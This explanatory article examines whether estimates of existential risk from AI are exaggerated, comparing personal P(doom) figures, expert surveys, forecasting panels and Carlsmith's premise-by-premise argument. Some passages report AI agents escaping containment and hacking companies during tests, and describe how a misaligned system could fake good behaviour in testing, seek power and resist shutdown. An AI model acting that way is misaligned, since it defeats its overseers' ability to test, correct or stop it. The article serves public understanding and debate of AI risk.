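# Are estimates of existential risk from AI exaggerated? The cases for safety engineering and for a pause

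## What is being estimated, and the main positions

Existential risk from artificial intelligence (AI) is the possibility that advanced AI systems cause human extinction or permanently deprive humanity of power over its future. Researchers, company heads and commentators have estimated its probability at anywhere from zero to near certainty, and people use those estimates to argue for policies ranging from ordinary product testing to a worldwide halt to training more capable systems. Much of the disagreement is real, but some of it arises because people assign similar probabilities to different events.

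### The terms

An *existential catastrophe* is either human extinction or a permanent and severe loss of humanity's power over its own future. Billions of people might survive the second kind. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (Grey and Segerie, 2025) counts a permanent totalitarian regime alongside extinction because humanity could not recover from either. Forecasting panels usually define a *global catastrophe*, which is less severe, as the death of more than 10% of all living people within five years. *The AI Risk Spectrum* sets its threshold for "catastrophic" risk at about the same share of the population, but counts people affected rather than people killed. It gives the Black Death and the 1918 influenza as examples of disasters on a scale that still permits recovery.

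*P(doom)* is a person's stated probability that AI causes an existential catastrophe. The earliest known use of the term was by a programmer in Boston in 2009, according to L'Express' *La probabilité que l'IA détruise l'humanité*. Eliezer Yudkowsky, co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), later popularised it. People define doom differently. Some mean literal extinction, as Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* points out, while others include the collapse of civilisation or the loss of human control over society. In every case the number is a subjective probability, which expresses a person's confidence and is not based on a measured frequency.

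These estimates consider two broad routes to catastrophe. People might use a very capable AI system as a weapon, in which case the system does exactly what its user wants. The system might also pursue aims that its developers or users did not intend, which is called *misalignment*. *Are AI existential risks real—and what should we do about them?* (Brookings, 2025) describes a harmless example. Developers trained an agent to collect points in a computer race, expecting it to win, but it learned to go round in circles collecting points instead. They could switch that agent off. *Loss of control* means that people can no longer correct, stop or contain an AI system, and the gravest scenarios combine it with misalignment.

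A *frontier model* is one of the most capable general AI models at a given time. By autumn 2026 such models could act as agents, carrying out computer tasks on their own. The Washington State broadcaster TVW reported that some had escaped containment during tests and hacked into real companies. In September, however, Axios cited the 2026 *International AI Safety Report* as concluding that current systems cannot cause a loss of control. To do so, they would first have to become much better at planning over long periods, hiding what they do and resisting shutdown. Most estimates of P(doom) therefore concern systems that do not exist yet.

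### How one set of beliefs yields several numbers

Suppose that a forecaster thinks it 20% likely that AI surpassing humans will exist by 2035, and 50% likely that it will exist by 2050. She also thinks that, once it exists, the chance of an existential catastrophe soon afterwards is 20%, and that half of those catastrophes would be extinctions. If weaker AI adds nothing to the danger, her probability for any date is a simple product:

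P(catastrophe by the date) = P(AI surpassing humans by the date) × P(catastrophe, given such AI)

She can then truthfully give her P(doom) as 20% "if such AI is built", 10% by 2050, or 4% by 2035, and her probability of extinction by 2035 as 2%. The largest figure is ten times the smallest, though all four reflect the same beliefs.

The condition matters most for MIRI. Aaron Scher, who works there, told TVW that if humanity builds superintelligent AI (AI far smarter than all humans) with current methods and understanding, it would go catastrophically wrong. Someone could accept this claim and still report a low P(doom) if they expect governments to stop anyone from building it.

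Two published estimates by Geoffrey Hinton, the Nobel laureate whose work underlies modern neural networks, differ in both outcome and time frame. Fortune's *'Godfather of AI' says AI is like a cute tiger cub* quotes his earlier estimate of a 10% to 20% chance that AI systems "will take over". In September 2026 a BBC interviewer asked him about a chance above 10% that AI kills all humans within a decade, and he replied that 10% seemed "not an unreasonable estimate", according to NDTV's *Could AI Kill All Humans Within 10 Years?*. The later estimate is graver, even though 10% is the bottom of his earlier range, because killing everyone is a narrower event than taking over and a decade is a short time. It also fits a change in his expected dates. *"AI教父"辛顿：AI灾难越来越近* (2026), from the Chinese technology desk 凤凰网科技, reports that he used to place the danger 30 to 50 years away, then 10 to 20, and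 now perhaps 10 or fewer.

Differing definitions do not explain all of the disagreement, however. Harford (2026), in *The problem with P(doom)*, cites a project that uses AI systems as forecasters. Their estimates of the chance that AI kills about a tenth of the world's population are under 0.5% by 2030 and under 5% by 2050. Harford also quotes Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment research at the AI company Anthropic and puts the chance that AI kills all humans at more than 10% "within the next decade". Hubinger's event is far worse and his deadline is earlier than 2050, so his estimate would be under 5% if the two forecasts were consistent, but it is more than twice that.

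### The estimates of public figures

The table below lists some of the most quoted personal estimates, with the outcome and date given with each. The Greek site Liberal.gr collected several of them in *Τεχνητή Νοημοσύνη* in 2024.

| Person | Estimate | Outcome | Date | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Roman Yampolskiy, AI safety researcher | 99.99% | "doom" | none | Axios |
| Dario Amodei, head of Anthropic | 10–25% | a catastrophic outcome | none | Axios |
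| Elon Musk, founder of xAI | 10–20% | the end of humanity | none | Liberal.gr |
| Geoffrey Hinton, earlier | 10–20% | AI takes over | none | Fortune |
| Geoffrey Hinton, September 2026 | about 10% | all humans killed | a decade | NDTV |
| Evan Hubinger, Anthropic | over 10% | all humans killed | a decade | Harford |
| Yann LeCun, formerly chief AI scientist at Meta | under 0.01% | AI wipes out humanity | none | Liberal.gr |

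Even a single person's number is unstable. Yampolskiy appears at 99.9% in Grey and Segerie's list and at 99.999999% in Liberal.gr's. The gap looks trivial, but it takes the implied chance of survival from one in a thousand to one in a hundred million, and no evidence could plausibly support a distinction that fine. Nor is the spread peculiar to celebrities: among researchers who answered one survey, the middle half of the answers ran from 1% to 25%, as Hanania notes in *Which Experts Should You Trust on AI Doom?*

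Hinton does not claim to have calculated his figure. He told CNN, in a remark that Axios quotes, that anybody who gives such a probability is "really just making a wild guess". Jensen Huang, head of the chip maker Nvidia, attacked him by name in September 2026 on much the same ground, saying that the number rested on neither science nor research. Hinton replied, according to 凤凰网's report *辛顿回怼黄仁勋* (2026), that he had not been making a prediction. He wanted to convey that something extremely serious might really happen, and he compared the figure to a warning that a car has a 10% chance of rolling over, which would stop anybody from getting in. The comparison is weaker than it looks, because crash records could support a figure for the car, and a listener who refuses to get in is assuming that the warning rests on evidence of that kind.

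### The dispute from 2023 to 2026

Public argument over these risks widened in March 2023, when the Future of Life Institute published *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), an open letter that has since gathered 31,810 signatures. The signatories called on all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model, for at least six months. They wanted the pause to be public and verifiable, and asked governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories did not act quickly. They did not ask for a halt to AI development in general.

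Two months later, the Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) announced a much shorter text, a one-sentence statement that "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority" alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, another pioneer of neural networks, signed it. Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Amodei also signed, and all three went on building frontier models. Meta's leaders did not sign.

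Official interest then waned. In July 2025 Brookings noted, and welcomed, that policymakers at that year's Paris summit had moved away from existential risk. Meanwhile, campaigners hardened their demands. In 2025 the Future of Life Institute published a statement calling for a prohibition on superintelligence until there is strong public support and broad scientific consensus that developers can build it safely. The same year Yudkowsky and Nate Soares published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*.

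For most of two years, the pessimists nonetheless seemed to be losing the argument, according to a Bloomberg analysis published in Greek by Insider.gr as *Bloomberg: Θα πεθάνουμε όλοι από την τεχνητή νοημοσύνη;* (2026). That changed in the summer of 2026, after OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken into another AI company during a test. On 8 September, Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic, saying that AI could "kill us all" by the end of the decade. Hubinger agreed with Coxon and said that Anthropic did not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligent systems, as NDTV Profit reported in *'10% Doesn't Seem Unreasonable'* (2026). Some outlets, including L'Express, mistakenly attributed Hubinger's 10% estimate to Coxon. Within days, Amodei called for slower development.

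The sceptics replied in the autumn, when the psychologist Steven Pinker exchanged open letters with the essayist Scott Alexander. Pinker (2026) distinguished AI safety from AI doom in *Will We All Go Together When We Go?*, published on 23 November.

### Unfounded, or too high?

Calling an estimate unfounded means that it lacks adequate support, while calling it too high means that the true risk is lower. People often make both complaints together, but they need different evidence and lead to different conclusions.

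The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor have made the first complaint most forcefully. In *AI existential risk probabilities are (still) too unreliable to inform policy*, a 2024 essay that they republished in autumn 2026, they argue that talk of P(doom) serves to "launder vague intuitions and fears through a facade of quantification". They warn that policymakers may mistake these numbers for the output of a validated method, when no such method exists. They do not accuse forecasters of intending to mislead or object to numerical forecasting in general, and Narayanan advises a forecasting panel on AI.

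If nobody has a method for estimating the risk, that counts against low numbers as much as high ones. A critic who rejects Hinton's 10% because no method produced it cannot replace it with LeCun's 0.01%, since no method produced that either. Hinton's own position is awkward because he says that nobody knows how to make the estimate, but also that it would be "very foolish" to assume a risk as low as 1%. He can hold both views only if something short of a method, such as a general argument about beings smarter than ourselves, is enough to rule out the low end.

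To show that the estimates are too high, critics need an argument about AI itself. Pinker, as quoted in Alexander's *An Open Letter To Steven Pinker On AI*, argues that intelligence is not a single quantity of power that can be extrapolated from animals to humans to machines. Any intelligent system, he says, solves some problems well and others badly, and can learn about the world only by observation and experiment. Alexander replies that GPT-6 is plainly more intelligent than GPT-3, that later models will be more intelligent still, and that at some point they will pass humans. Brookings based its view in 2025 on the grounds that general intelligence seemed remote and that AI agents were nowhere near doing AI research at the level of an ordinary technician. An argument based on current capabilities has to be made again as the systems improve.

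Narayanan and Kapoor make both complaints, in separate works. In *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025), they argue against treating AI as something like a separate, potentially superintelligent species, and compare it instead to electricity and the internet. A reader could reject that comparison and still accept everything they say about the risk estimates.

### Making systems safe, and ceasing to build them

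People also tend to treat two policy questions as one: how to make AI systems safe, and whether to stop building more capable ones. Safety work includes alignment research, testing before release, and shutdown mechanisms. A *pause* is a halt to training or releasing models beyond a stated level. The signatories of the 2023 open letter wanted both, with laboratories and outside experts using the pause to write shared safety protocols. The extinction statement mentions neither, which helps explain how the heads of the leading laboratories and some of their harshest critics could both sign it.

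A person's P(doom) does not determine which policy they favour. In 2024 Musk put the risk at 10% to 20% and added that the likely good outcome outweighed the bad one. Yampolskiy thought Musk's number was a little too conservative and wanted to abandon development immediately, because he believes that controlling advanced AI will be almost impossible. Craig Kaplan, an AI entrepreneur, puts the risk at 10%. Shapira's *"Superintelligence.com" Founder's Plan To Get P(Doom) Below 0.01%* describes his proposal to reduce it by building a "personal superintelligence" for each of millions of people, then connecting these systems in networks where they check one another's work.

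People who doubt the numbers can also favour caution. Harford suspects that trading P(doom) estimates may be a way to avoid serious conversation, but he counts preventing AI from killing everyone among the subjects that deserve one. In *A big-tent or small-tent AI safety movement?*, Narayanan and Kapoor call warnings of existential risk sincere but wrong, but they also complain that governments systematically underinvest in resilience against pandemics and cyberattacks. Brookings considered the danger remote and still wanted research on misalignment to continue. LeCun, who thinks fears of an AI takeover are overblown, has argued that the biggest danger is centralised control of AI, because AI will mediate everything people read and hear (quoted by TVW). Some sceptics also fear that talk of doomsday could lead to regulation that favours the largest companies over smaller competitors.

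Support for a pause does not depend on a high estimate either. The 2023 open letter gives no probability. Its signatories held that developers should build powerful systems only once there is well-justified confidence that the effects will be positive and the risks manageable, with more confidence required when the possible effects are larger. This position puts the burden of proof on developers, so someone who regards every published P(doom) as worthless could have signed the letter without contradiction. The signatories' stated worries included propaganda and job losses as well as the loss of control over civilisation.

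## What surveys and forecasting panels say about the risk

To learn what informed people in general believe about the risk, rather than just a few famous ones, researchers have polled AI scientists several times and paid skilled forecasters to make predictions and defend them. The typical answer was 0.38% in one group and about 50% in another. Much of that range comes from differences in who was asked and how the question was defined.

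### The survey of AI researchers

Katja Grace of AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley, has led the Expert Survey on Progress in AI four times since 2016. For the 2023 round, her team wrote to about 20,000 people who had recently published at six leading AI conferences and journals, and 2,778 took part. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart et al., 2024) reports that 1,321 of them answered the most general question about extinction, on how probable it is that future AI advances will cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". The median answer was 5%. A minority gave very high numbers, which raised the mean to 16.2%.

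Other respondents were randomly assigned a variant of the question. For 655 of them, it was limited to the next 100 years, and they gave a median of 5% and a mean of 14.4%. Another 661 estimated the chance that human inability to control advanced AI would cause the same outcome, and they gave a median of 10% and a mean of 19.4%. That mean is 3.2 points higher than the mean for the original question, even though catastrophes caused by losing control are only some of those AI might cause, and so cannot be more probable than all of them together. Based on the published sample sizes and spreads, the gap is about 2.7 standard errors, so chance differences between the groups are unlikely to explain it. Perhaps the mention of losing control made disaster easier to imagine.

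Another question shows how much the mean depends on wording. Grace and colleagues asked respondents to assume that "high-level machine intelligence" will exist, meaning machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Respondents then divided 100% among outcomes ranging from extremely good to extremely bad, with extinction as an example of the latter. The median for extremely bad outcomes was again 5%, but the mean was only 9%. Assuming that such machines exist should, if anything, raise the estimate, but having to assign probability to good outcomes as well seems to restrain people who would otherwise give very high numbers. The median is the safer figure to quote because it changed less between the questions.

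The wording of a question can greatly change people's estimates. Grace and colleagues cite a study by Ezra Karger and others in which college graduates estimated existential risk from AI, and two ways of asking produced answers nearly six orders of magnitude apart. People gave much lower numbers when they were first shown the odds of some rare events as examples. Grace and colleagues concede that AI researchers might show a similar effect, though perhaps a weaker one because they have more training with numbers. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* raised a related objection, that the way the questions were framed lends support to the idea of an AI apocalypse.

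### Whether worried researchers skewed the result

Only 15% of the people Grace and colleagues contacted took the 2023 survey. If the other 85% all thought the risk negligible, the true median would be close to zero, and we couldn't rule that out from the answers alone. Scott Alexander raised this problem about earlier surveys in Astral Codex Ten's *Updated Look At Long-Term AI Risks*, suggesting that the least speculative people might think the whole issue stupid and never return the form.

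Grace replied to this criticism in AI Impacts' *FAQ*. The invitation described the topic as "the future of AI progress" and did not mention risk, so most recipients had no reason to decline because of it. About 15% of those who looked at the questions left without answering any, but they could see only the first three pages, and extinction came up only on the third. Of those who answered at least one question, 95% reached the end. Even if the people who dropped out or skipped the extinction question were the least worried, the median would still be 5%.

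Grace accepts that AI safety researchers are probably more likely to take part, but only 10.3% of respondents said that the social impacts of smarter-than-human machines had been a particular interest of theirs. Her best evidence is that respondents who had given the subject little or very little thought, which meant a few conversations at most, also gave a median of 5%. This matches the headline figure, so enthusiasts cannot have produced it.

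Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues report in the peer-reviewed version of the paper that most groups responded at similar rates. AI Impacts lists the exceptions. Women took part less often and expected less extreme outcomes, good or bad. Researchers who had studied as undergraduates in Asia also took part less often, but they gave higher probabilities of extinction or disempowerment, so their lower participation pulled the result down.

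This largely answers the charge that worried researchers inflated the median. But if people who can hardly remember thinking about the question give the same median as everyone else, 5% may be little more than a conventional way of saying "unlikely, but I wouldn't rule it out". Grace sees little reason to think the forecasts highly reliable. She values them because they refute the assumption that nobody who works in AI is worried about existential risk, and the survey does support that more modest claim.

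### The round of December 2024

Grace's team carried out the fourth round in December 2024 and published it in September 2026. According to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian press account, they wrote to 19,874 addresses and received 2,052 replies (10%). They analysed 1,580 of these after removing people they had invited by mistake. On the general question, the mean was 18.3%, and the median had risen from 5% to 10%.

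The doubling makes the change look bigger than it was. People tend to answer such questions in round numbers, so the median can jump from 5% to 10% when a small share of respondents give higher answers. In 2023, between 41% and 51% of respondents gave at least 10%, depending on the wording. In 2024, the figure for all three wordings together was 51%. The mean on the general question rose by only about two points, and some of that rise may reflect a change in who replied, since the response rate fell from 15% to 10%. The survey team also thinks researchers at the leading AI companies are probably underrepresented, because those companies now publish less at the venues the team samples from.

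Respondents who took the risk seriously disagreed on what to do about it. Asked which pace of AI progress over the next five years would make them most optimistic, 34% chose a faster pace, 34% a slower one and 29% the current one. They also worried more about some other harms than about extinction. While 83% thought the spread of false information deserved substantial or extreme concern, 46% thought the same of powerful AI with badly set goals. Portfolio also cites a separate study of more than 4,000 AI researchers, in which only 3% named existential risk as their primary concern when answering in their own words. Someone can consistently put the chance of extinction at 10% and still worry more about harms that are nearly certain.

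### The tournament of experts and superforecasters

AI researchers know their field, but nobody has shown that they are good at prediction. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament to compare subject experts with superforecasters, people with a measured record of accurate short-range forecasts. Karger and colleagues reported the results in 2023. The median probability that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 was 3% among the AI experts and 0.38% among the superforecasters.

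The organisers also wanted to know whether people with opposing views could persuade one another. Participants argued for months, with payment as an incentive, but the two groups' views did not converge. If one side had only lacked facts the other had, the debate should have narrowed the gap. That it didn't suggests the groups disagreed about what to assume at the start and how much weight to give an argument about something that has never happened.

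### What the tournament's early results show

In the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk*, the tournament's organisers compared forecasts with outcomes for the 38 questions, out of 172, that could be checked by 2025. Four of the outcomes concerned progress in AI. Three were scores on standard tests of language models, and the fourth was a gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad, which AI systems achieved in July 2025. Superforecasters and experts both underestimated this progress, superforecasters by more. On average, superforecasters had given the four outcomes a probability of 9.7%, and experts 24.6%. For the Olympiad result alone, the figures were 2.3% and 8.6%.

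The experts' success in forecasting AI progress is a weaker reason to trust them about extinction than it might seem, because across all the resolved questions, experts forecasting in their own fields were about as accurate as superforecasters. Both groups were too optimistic about green technology, the experts more so. The experts predicted that machines would capture 0.60 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air in 2024, and the superforecasters predicted 0.32 million, but the actual figure was 0.01 million. The experts had more faith in the technology in both fields, which made their forecasts more accurate than the superforecasters' on AI but less accurate on carbon capture.

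The organisers found that the correlations between participants' short-run accuracy and their estimates of the various risks by 2100 were all close to zero. This was a weak test, because it used only 38 questions and the most and least accurate groups in the tournament differed little in skill, by 0.18 standard deviations. Some critics doubt that anyone can measure skill at forecasting events this rare. For now, neither the superforecasters' record nor the experts' better guesses about AI tests is a reason to give extra weight to their respective estimates of 0.38% and 3%.

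Forecasters who underestimated AI progress have reason to raise their probability that sufficiently powerful AI will exist by 2100, but a mathematics medal provides very little evidence about whether such AI would lead to catastrophe. If the superforecasters tripled their probability that such AI will exist and changed nothing else, their 0.38% estimate would rise to about 1.1%, still well below the experts' figure.

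### The 2026 expert panel

The institute also runs a standing panel of AI experts, superforecasters and members of the public, the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP). Its survey of May and June 2026, which the organisers describe in Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, included a question about a global catastrophe directly caused by AI. The threshold was the usual one, the death of more than a tenth of humanity within five years. Forecasters answered for two scenarios. If progress is slow, AI in 2030 is a capable assistant to human workers. If it is rapid, AI matches or surpasses the best humans at both mental and physical tasks. The experts' median forecasts were:

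| AI progress by 2030 | Catastrophe by 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| Rapid | 1% | 5% | 10% |

In their written explanations, optimists and pessimists agreed that faster progress raises the risk because it leaves less time for policy and society to adapt. They disagreed about whether a disaster would ever grow large enough to kill a tenth of humanity. Some expected smaller disasters to come first and lead to protective rules.

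None of these figures is an overall forecast, which would require weighting each scenario by its probability. The panel's best-known figure on that point is 23%, the average answer when the institute asked what share of panel members would say in 2030 that the rapid scenario came closest to reality. According to a comment under Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP*, the institute's report at first gave this as a plain probability, and its staff corrected it after readers objected. The two can differ because a forecaster who was sure that 23% of the panel would choose the rapid scenario would answer 23%, whatever chance she gave to rapid progress itself.

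Experts also disagree a great deal, which the medians don't show. Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) found in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* that about half of the total variation in the panel's forecasts comes from disagreement between experts, and the other half comes from each expert's own uncertainty.

The pattern is different for smaller disasters. The median expert gave a 62% chance that by 2050 an AI-driven event will kill at least 50 people or cause $100 billion in damage. The median superforecaster gave 70%, and the public 35%. So the superforecasters of 2022 were probably sceptical because they doubted that a serious accident would escalate enough to end humanity, rather than because they thought AI harmless.

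### Groups selected for their concern

Some of the highest estimates come from people who were already interested in the danger. In February 2026, 59 leaders and prominent thinkers in AI safety and existential risk answered a survey before a summit on existential security. Their median probability of human extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100 was 25%, and the mean was 34%. The question covered any cause, not just AI, and the 59 include only respondents who agreed to make their answers public.

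Selection of this kind is an old problem. Alexander recalls that in a survey from 2012 to 2014, people in the philosophy of AI and other speculative fields put the chance of an existential catastrophe at about 20%, while those in ordinary technical research put it at about 7%. A critic can say that people start studying existential risk because they already believe in it. A defender can answer that those who have studied it longest know most about it. The numbers fit both explanations, so we cannot tell from them whether the safety leaders' median estimate of 25% is accurate or inflated by selection.

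People who attended a public event on AI existential risk at Harvard University gave higher estimates than AI researchers had. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that, before the event began, their median answer to an adapted form of Grace's general question fell in the band from 40% to 60%, and their mean was 50.5%. The organisers think self-selection probably explains much of the gap. They had also added the word "unimpeded" to the question, and AI had advanced for two years between the surveys.

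Filmed interviews by the non-profit Palisade Research with current and former staff of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic have the same limitation. SMARTmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří* reports that Geoffrey Irving, who has worked at two of the three companies, put the chance of extinction at about one half, and Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind put it at 10% or more. Palisade found the participants through its own contacts and acknowledges that those who agreed mostly had something to say. The interviews show that some people inside the companies hold these views, but not how common the views are.

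### Asking the language models

In *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026), the psychologist Julian Kauk asked 241 language models from 33 developers Grace's general question, word for word, five times at each reasoning setting. The median answer was 10.0%. The middle 90% of answers ranged from 3.5% to 15.8% for the models, compared with 0% to 70% for the 1,321 researchers in 2023. At default settings, 88% of the models' answers gave loss of control over AI as the main cause.

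Kauk warns against treating these results as 241 further opinions, although they agree closely with one another and match the median of the latest researcher survey. The models learn from overlapping collections of human writing, which include published expert polls, and their developers then train them further in what to say. In their explanations, 18% referred to surveys, experts, forecasters or the like. The answers are probably in large part an average of what people have already written.

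A little arithmetic shows how much this matters. If n estimates have equally large errors, and any two errors have a correlation of ρ, then averaging them is worth only as much as averaging this many independent estimates:

n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

If the correlation between models is 0.5, 241 models are equivalent to about two independent estimates. Nobody has measured the real correlation, but shared training data could easily make it higher. Even two would be too many if the models have no information of their own and only repeat human estimates, because they would then add no evidence.

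Kauk also found that more expensive models, which tend to be more capable, gave higher estimates. For a typical model, the figure rose from 7.0% at the lowest prices to 13.2% at the highest. Simple repetition explains this pattern less well. The higher estimates might reflect better information about the danger, or only more of what people have written about it. Kauk suggests withholding published estimates from a model's training data and seeing whether its answer changes, which could help to decide between these explanations.

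### Which figures can be compared

The table sets out the main results.

| Group | Year of answers | Outcome | Deadline | Median |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI researchers, general question | 2023 | existential catastrophe from AI | none | 5% |
| AI researchers, loss-of-control question | 2023 | existential catastrophe from inability to control AI | none | 10% |
| AI researchers, question with a deadline | 2023 | existential catastrophe from AI | 100 years | 5% |
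| AI researchers, general question | 2024 | existential catastrophe from AI | none | 10% |
| Tournament AI experts | 2022 | extinction from AI | 2100 | 3% |
| Tournament superforecasters | 2022 | extinction from AI | 2100 | 0.38% |
| LEAP experts, if progress is slow | 2026 | AI kills over 10% of people within five years | 2100 | 2% |
| LEAP experts, if progress is rapid | 2026 | AI kills over 10% of people within five years | 2100 | 10% |
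| Safety leaders | 2026 | extinction or permanent disempowerment from any cause | 2100 | 25% |
| Harvard audience, before the event | not stated | existential catastrophe from AI, adapted question | none | 40–60% |
| 241 language models | 2026 | existential catastrophe from AI | none | 10% |

Readers can compare the two general-question rows for AI researchers, allowing for the lower response rate in 2024. They can also compare the two tournament rows, since both groups answered the same question in the same year. The LEAP rows show how the same panel's forecast changes with the pace of progress. The language models answered the same question as the researchers, but comparing the answers shows only how closely the models match humans, not whether either is right.

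Most other comparisons are misleading. The researchers' 10% and the LEAP experts' 10% cover different outcomes. A plague that killed a tenth of humanity and left the rest to recover would count only under LEAP's definition, while a permanent loss of power without mass deaths would count only under the researchers'. The LEAP figure also assumes rapid progress. The tournament and LEAP rows share a deadline but concern different events. Sudden extinction would meet LEAP's definition, so a consistent forecaster must consider LEAP's event at least as likely as sudden extinction. Yet the tournament experts' 3% for extinction is higher than the LEAP experts' 2% for their event under slow progress.

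In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 272 experts judged 18 of 24 AI risks to have a more than 10% chance of catastrophic outcomes between 2025 and 2030 if business continued as usual. The study counted more than a million deaths or a financial loss above $100 billion as catastrophic, so the result is less alarming than it sounds when compared with the figures in the table.

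## The case that the risk is high

Surveys about the risk seldom show how people reached their numbers. The philosopher Joseph Carlsmith wrote *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021) at Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation. He broke the argument into six premises and gave each a probability, so readers can see where they disagree. He estimated the risk at about 5%, while others with similar worries reach 50% or near certainty.

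### Why a machine would seek power

The argument starts from the premise that a system that makes plans will usually carry them out better if it has more money and computing power and if nobody can interfere. It therefore has a reason to gain power and to stop people from switching it off, even if its developers never gave it either goal. Carlsmith contrasts this with an accident at a nuclear plant, where contamination is hard to clean up but isn't trying to spread. A power-seeking system would actively work against the people trying to contain it.

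Many writers also compare humanity's position to that of chimpanzees, whose fate now depends on a more intelligent species. Carlsmith finds this comparison suggestive but far from conclusive. Chimpanzees are much more intelligent than mice, yet they never controlled what happened to mice. Chimpanzees also had no control over how humans evolved, while people can control much of how they build AI.

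### Carlsmith's six premises

Carlsmith's argument is about AI systems that outperform the best humans at tasks that bring power, such as scientific research, military strategy or persuasion. These systems also make and carry out plans, and understand how gaining or losing power over people would affect those plans. He calls them APS systems, for "advanced, planning, strategically aware". The premises in the table cover the period up to 2070, and each probability assumes that all the premises above it are true.

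| Premise | Probability | Product so far |
|---|---|---|
| Feasibility: building APS systems becomes possible and affordable | 65% | 65% |
| Incentives: people have strong reasons to build them | 80% | 52% |
| Alignment difficulty: systems that won't seek power in unintended ways are much harder to build than systems that will but still look attractive to deploy | 40% | 20.8% |
| Serious damage: some deployed systems seek power in ways that together cause over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 13.5% |
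| Disempowerment: this grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% | 5.4% |
| Catastrophe: that loss is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

Carlsmith bases his feasibility figure on his own forecast of AI progress, which he does not defend in the report. On incentives, he expects planning to be necessary or very helpful for many of the tasks people want AI to do. He reserves the remaining 20% mainly for the possibility that collections of specialised systems do those tasks instead.

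Alignment may be difficult because machine learning developers search for a system that scores well on behaviour they can measure, but do not directly control or understand its objectives. Carlsmith nevertheless gives this premise a probability of only 40%. A system can be safe in practice without being perfectly aligned, as long as it does not seek power in the situations it actually meets. Developers can limit those situations, restrict what the system can do and train hard against any power-seeking they see. He expects ordinary testing to expose many problems before release. A system could pass these tests by pretending to behave well, but it would have to care about being deployed and keep its deception hidden, and he is unsure how common that would be.

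A trillion dollars of damage is about six times the cost of Hurricane Katrina. If flawed systems are tempting to use, Carlsmith expects the least responsible developers and users to go first and put pressure on others to follow. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) warn in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* that a contest between the United States and China could similarly start a race to the bottom on safety. Carlsmith's main reasons for doubt are that smaller failures would probably come first and prompt a response, and that companies have their own strong reasons to avoid trillion-dollar mistakes.

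He thinks it is far from inevitable that even such damage would disempower humanity. After a bad incident, companies might recall products and governments might pass laws or ban some systems. Countries have already held back from human cloning and reduced their use of nuclear power. But correction could fail if AI systems automated AI research and capabilities rose too fast for anyone to respond. Safer systems might also cost more or perform worse, so that cautious developers fell behind. Or a misaligned system might behave well for a long time after deployment, until people could do little to stop it even if they caught it misbehaving.

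The possibility of very fast progress is easier to take seriously now than when Carlsmith wrote. Rendall and colleagues think AI may have begun to speed up its own development, because AI engineers now rely heavily on coding agents. They also cite sceptics who point out that even brilliant ideas must go through procurement and production.

Carlsmith admits that he hasn't thought very much about the 95% he assigns to the last premise. Someone might reject that premise because they expect AI systems that take over to create a good future themselves.

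The product is 5.1%, which he rounds to 5%. In May 2022 he added a note raising his estimate to more than 10%, without publishing new figures for the premises. He asks readers to treat all these numbers as tentative. His own central estimate moved between 1% and 10% depending on his mood, and when he assigned low and high probabilities to the premises, the result ranged from about 1% to about 40%. He also notes that the people he talks to most about the subject are heavily selected for being worried about it.

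### Which premises carry the result

Halving the probability of any one premise halves the product, so a critic who wants a lower estimate can challenge whichever premise looks weakest. Raising a premise from 95% to 100% barely increases the result, but raising one from 40% to 100% more than doubles it. The table changes two of Carlsmith's premises at a time and leaves the other four unchanged.

| Change | Product |
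|---|---|
| None | 5.1% |
| Serious damage and catastrophe raised to 100% | 8.3% |
| Feasibility and incentives raised to 100% | 9.9% |
| Alignment difficulty and disempowerment halved to 20% | 1.3% |
| Alignment difficulty and disempowerment doubled to 80% | 20.6% |

Carlsmith's estimate depends more on alignment difficulty and disempowerment than on how soon very capable AI will arrive, which is the subject of much of the public argument. Complete certainty that people can build APS systems by 2070, and will have strong reasons to, raises his original figure only from 5.1% to 9.9%. Moderate changes to alignment difficulty and disempowerment move it between 1.3% and 20.6%. Two people who both expect powerful AI within a decade can therefore disagree widely about the danger if they differ on how hard it is to build systems that do not seek power, and on whether people could recover from a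 serious failure.

### Whether multiplying misleads

Some of Carlsmith's readers think his method makes the risk look too small. In *Eli's review of "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"*, the forecaster Eli Lifland argues that Carlsmith should ask how humanity could reach a state in which catastrophe is extremely unlikely, rather than how it might avoid a catastrophe. Suppose that reaching such a state requires developers to solve alignment, all their competitors to adopt the solution, and nobody to use the resulting systems to seize power. Even if each step has an 80% chance given the ones before it, the chance of lasting safety is only 51%. The other 49% includes both catastrophes and futures in which humanity survives for a long time without ever becoming secure.

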